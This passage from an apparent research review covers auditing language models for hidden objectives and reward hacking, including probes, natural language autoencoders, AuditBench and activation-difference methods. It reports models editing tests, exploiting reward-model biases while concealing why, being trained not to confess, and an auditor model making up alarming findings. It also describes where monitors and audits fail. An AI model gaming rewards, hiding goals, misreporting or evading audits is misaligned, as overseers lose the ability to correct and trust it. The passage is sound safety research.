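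The monitors' performance depended heavily on how shortcuts were labeled in training. Because a model that deletes one failing test may still fail another, the researchers compared monitors trained to detect all shortcuts with monitors trained to detect only successful ones. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful shortcuts had an AUROC of only 0.133 to 0.650 for detecting shortcuts in general, and some tended to score shortcuts lower than honest work. Training on all shortcuts raised the range to 0.962 to 0.998. A probe can therefore learn to detect whether cheating worked and be nearly useless for detecting cheating. Similarly, a direction for expected success may be little help in identifying what a model is trying to achieve.

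Training against a monitor could teach a model to evade it, but this mostly did not happen when Jiang, Li and colleagues penalised detected shortcuts during reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the monitor remained accurate. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) likewise found that a monitor built for an earlier version of a coding model still worked after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Activations may not be enough for agents in other settings, though. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, which covers household and shopping tasks, concludes that mitigation can't rely on activations alone.

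These probes probably wouldn't flag an agent like the one in CoinRun. It doesn't exploit a flaw in the reward, so nothing would lead it to represent its behavior as cheating. A language model with a misgeneralized goal could likewise be wrong about what its developers wanted without any internal sign of gaming or deceit.

### Turning activations into text

To find a goal like that, an auditor needs to know what an internal state is about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt version, training minimises the average of

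$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. For the Claude models the researchers studied, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be processing as it read a passage.

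In one experiment that involves reward directly, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations included the fact that even numbers were rewarded. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted both versions back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two, it gave odd numbers much more often.

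The descriptions identify what is rewarded, which a general score can't do. But the behaviour depends heavily on details such as the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also described this reward to the model, and a goal that came from past changes to the model's weights might be harder to put into words.

A harder test uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had deliberately given a hidden objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. In the new experiment, an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not just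 notice that it favored chocolate.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of audits with this tool and in less than 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The new tool helped agents find that connection, which a general score can't do, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the tool gave no benefit.

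The descriptions also contain false details. A claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true, but specific claims are less often correct than claims about a text's theme. This makes misgeneralized goals harder to detect, because the intended and mistaken goals may share a theme and differ only in a detail. For example, "The agent wants to finish the level" could accurately describe an agent that wants the coin or one that wants to reach the end of the level.

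The descriptions also depend on the layer. Those from about two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. This model had also been trained on documents that spelled out the cause, so it already had a concept of it to describe. There would probably be no such documents for a goal that training instilled by accident.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar objective. They found one feature that was active when the model wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also on the documents describing the biases. Rewarded behaviours with nothing else in common had apparently come to share a feature, as we would expect if the generic view were right. But the feature may represent what reward models score highly rather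 than what is good, and in the original model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers did not test whether the feature would have helped an auditor find the objective.

### Audits across many hidden behaviours

Results from one model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All received further training not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any one was correct.

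The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or change activations helped less, and only with some models. These tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. The agent did slightly worse with them on models that had received the stronger training.

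Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One model gave hard-coded answers to programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Auditors using a general score would probably have the same difficulty, because they would still have to work out why an outcome ranked highly.

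Some audits may fail because the target model only weakly shows the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. The paper's audit, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven. AuditBench's main results come from Llama models, so weak behaviours may explain fewer of the failures among those results.

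Better auditors could also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 until it matched the larger Opus 4.6 at auditing. In their first attempts, the auditor learned to earn reward by making up alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they kept false alarms low by including models with nothing to find.

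### When test models are too easy to read

Deliberately trained test models may make detection look easier than it is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

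$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{after}}_j(x) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right)$$

Here j is the token's position and N is the number of texts. The difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, the researchers added the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

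An agent that could use these differences identified the general subject of training for 91 percent of 33 test models. The best agent that could only question the models identified it for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. But the trace that training left was weak or absent after the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. It also shrank when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the narrow training data. With equal amounts of each, agents failed to identify the subject reliably in any setting.

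This may partly explain the uneven results in AuditBench. The models trained on conversations saw 3,000 examples of the hidden behaviour and 3,000 ordinary conversations, while the others learned from 40,000 documents about the behaviour. The ordinary conversations may have removed much of the trace that would have helped the tools. The maze models of Han and colleagues and the models trained to prefer a single word were also trained narrowly. A developer who rewards thousands of different tasks might find a much weaker link between any one of them and a shared direction.

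An auditor who scores outcomes only for the default assistant could also miss a goal that belongs to another character. Gemma's preference probe, for example, favoured harmful answers only when the model played an evil character. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally, and an auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When a tool made the model write the user's messages instead, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

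That technique is not reliable either, because it failed on the hidden-objective model of Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues after the model was trained to conceal its objective. Auditors using probes could score the same outcomes while the model plays several characters. They would also need to check the probe's scores against the model's choices for each character, because a probe fitted to the original assistant failed to predict the preferences of a sadistic character that researchers had trained into Qwen's weights.
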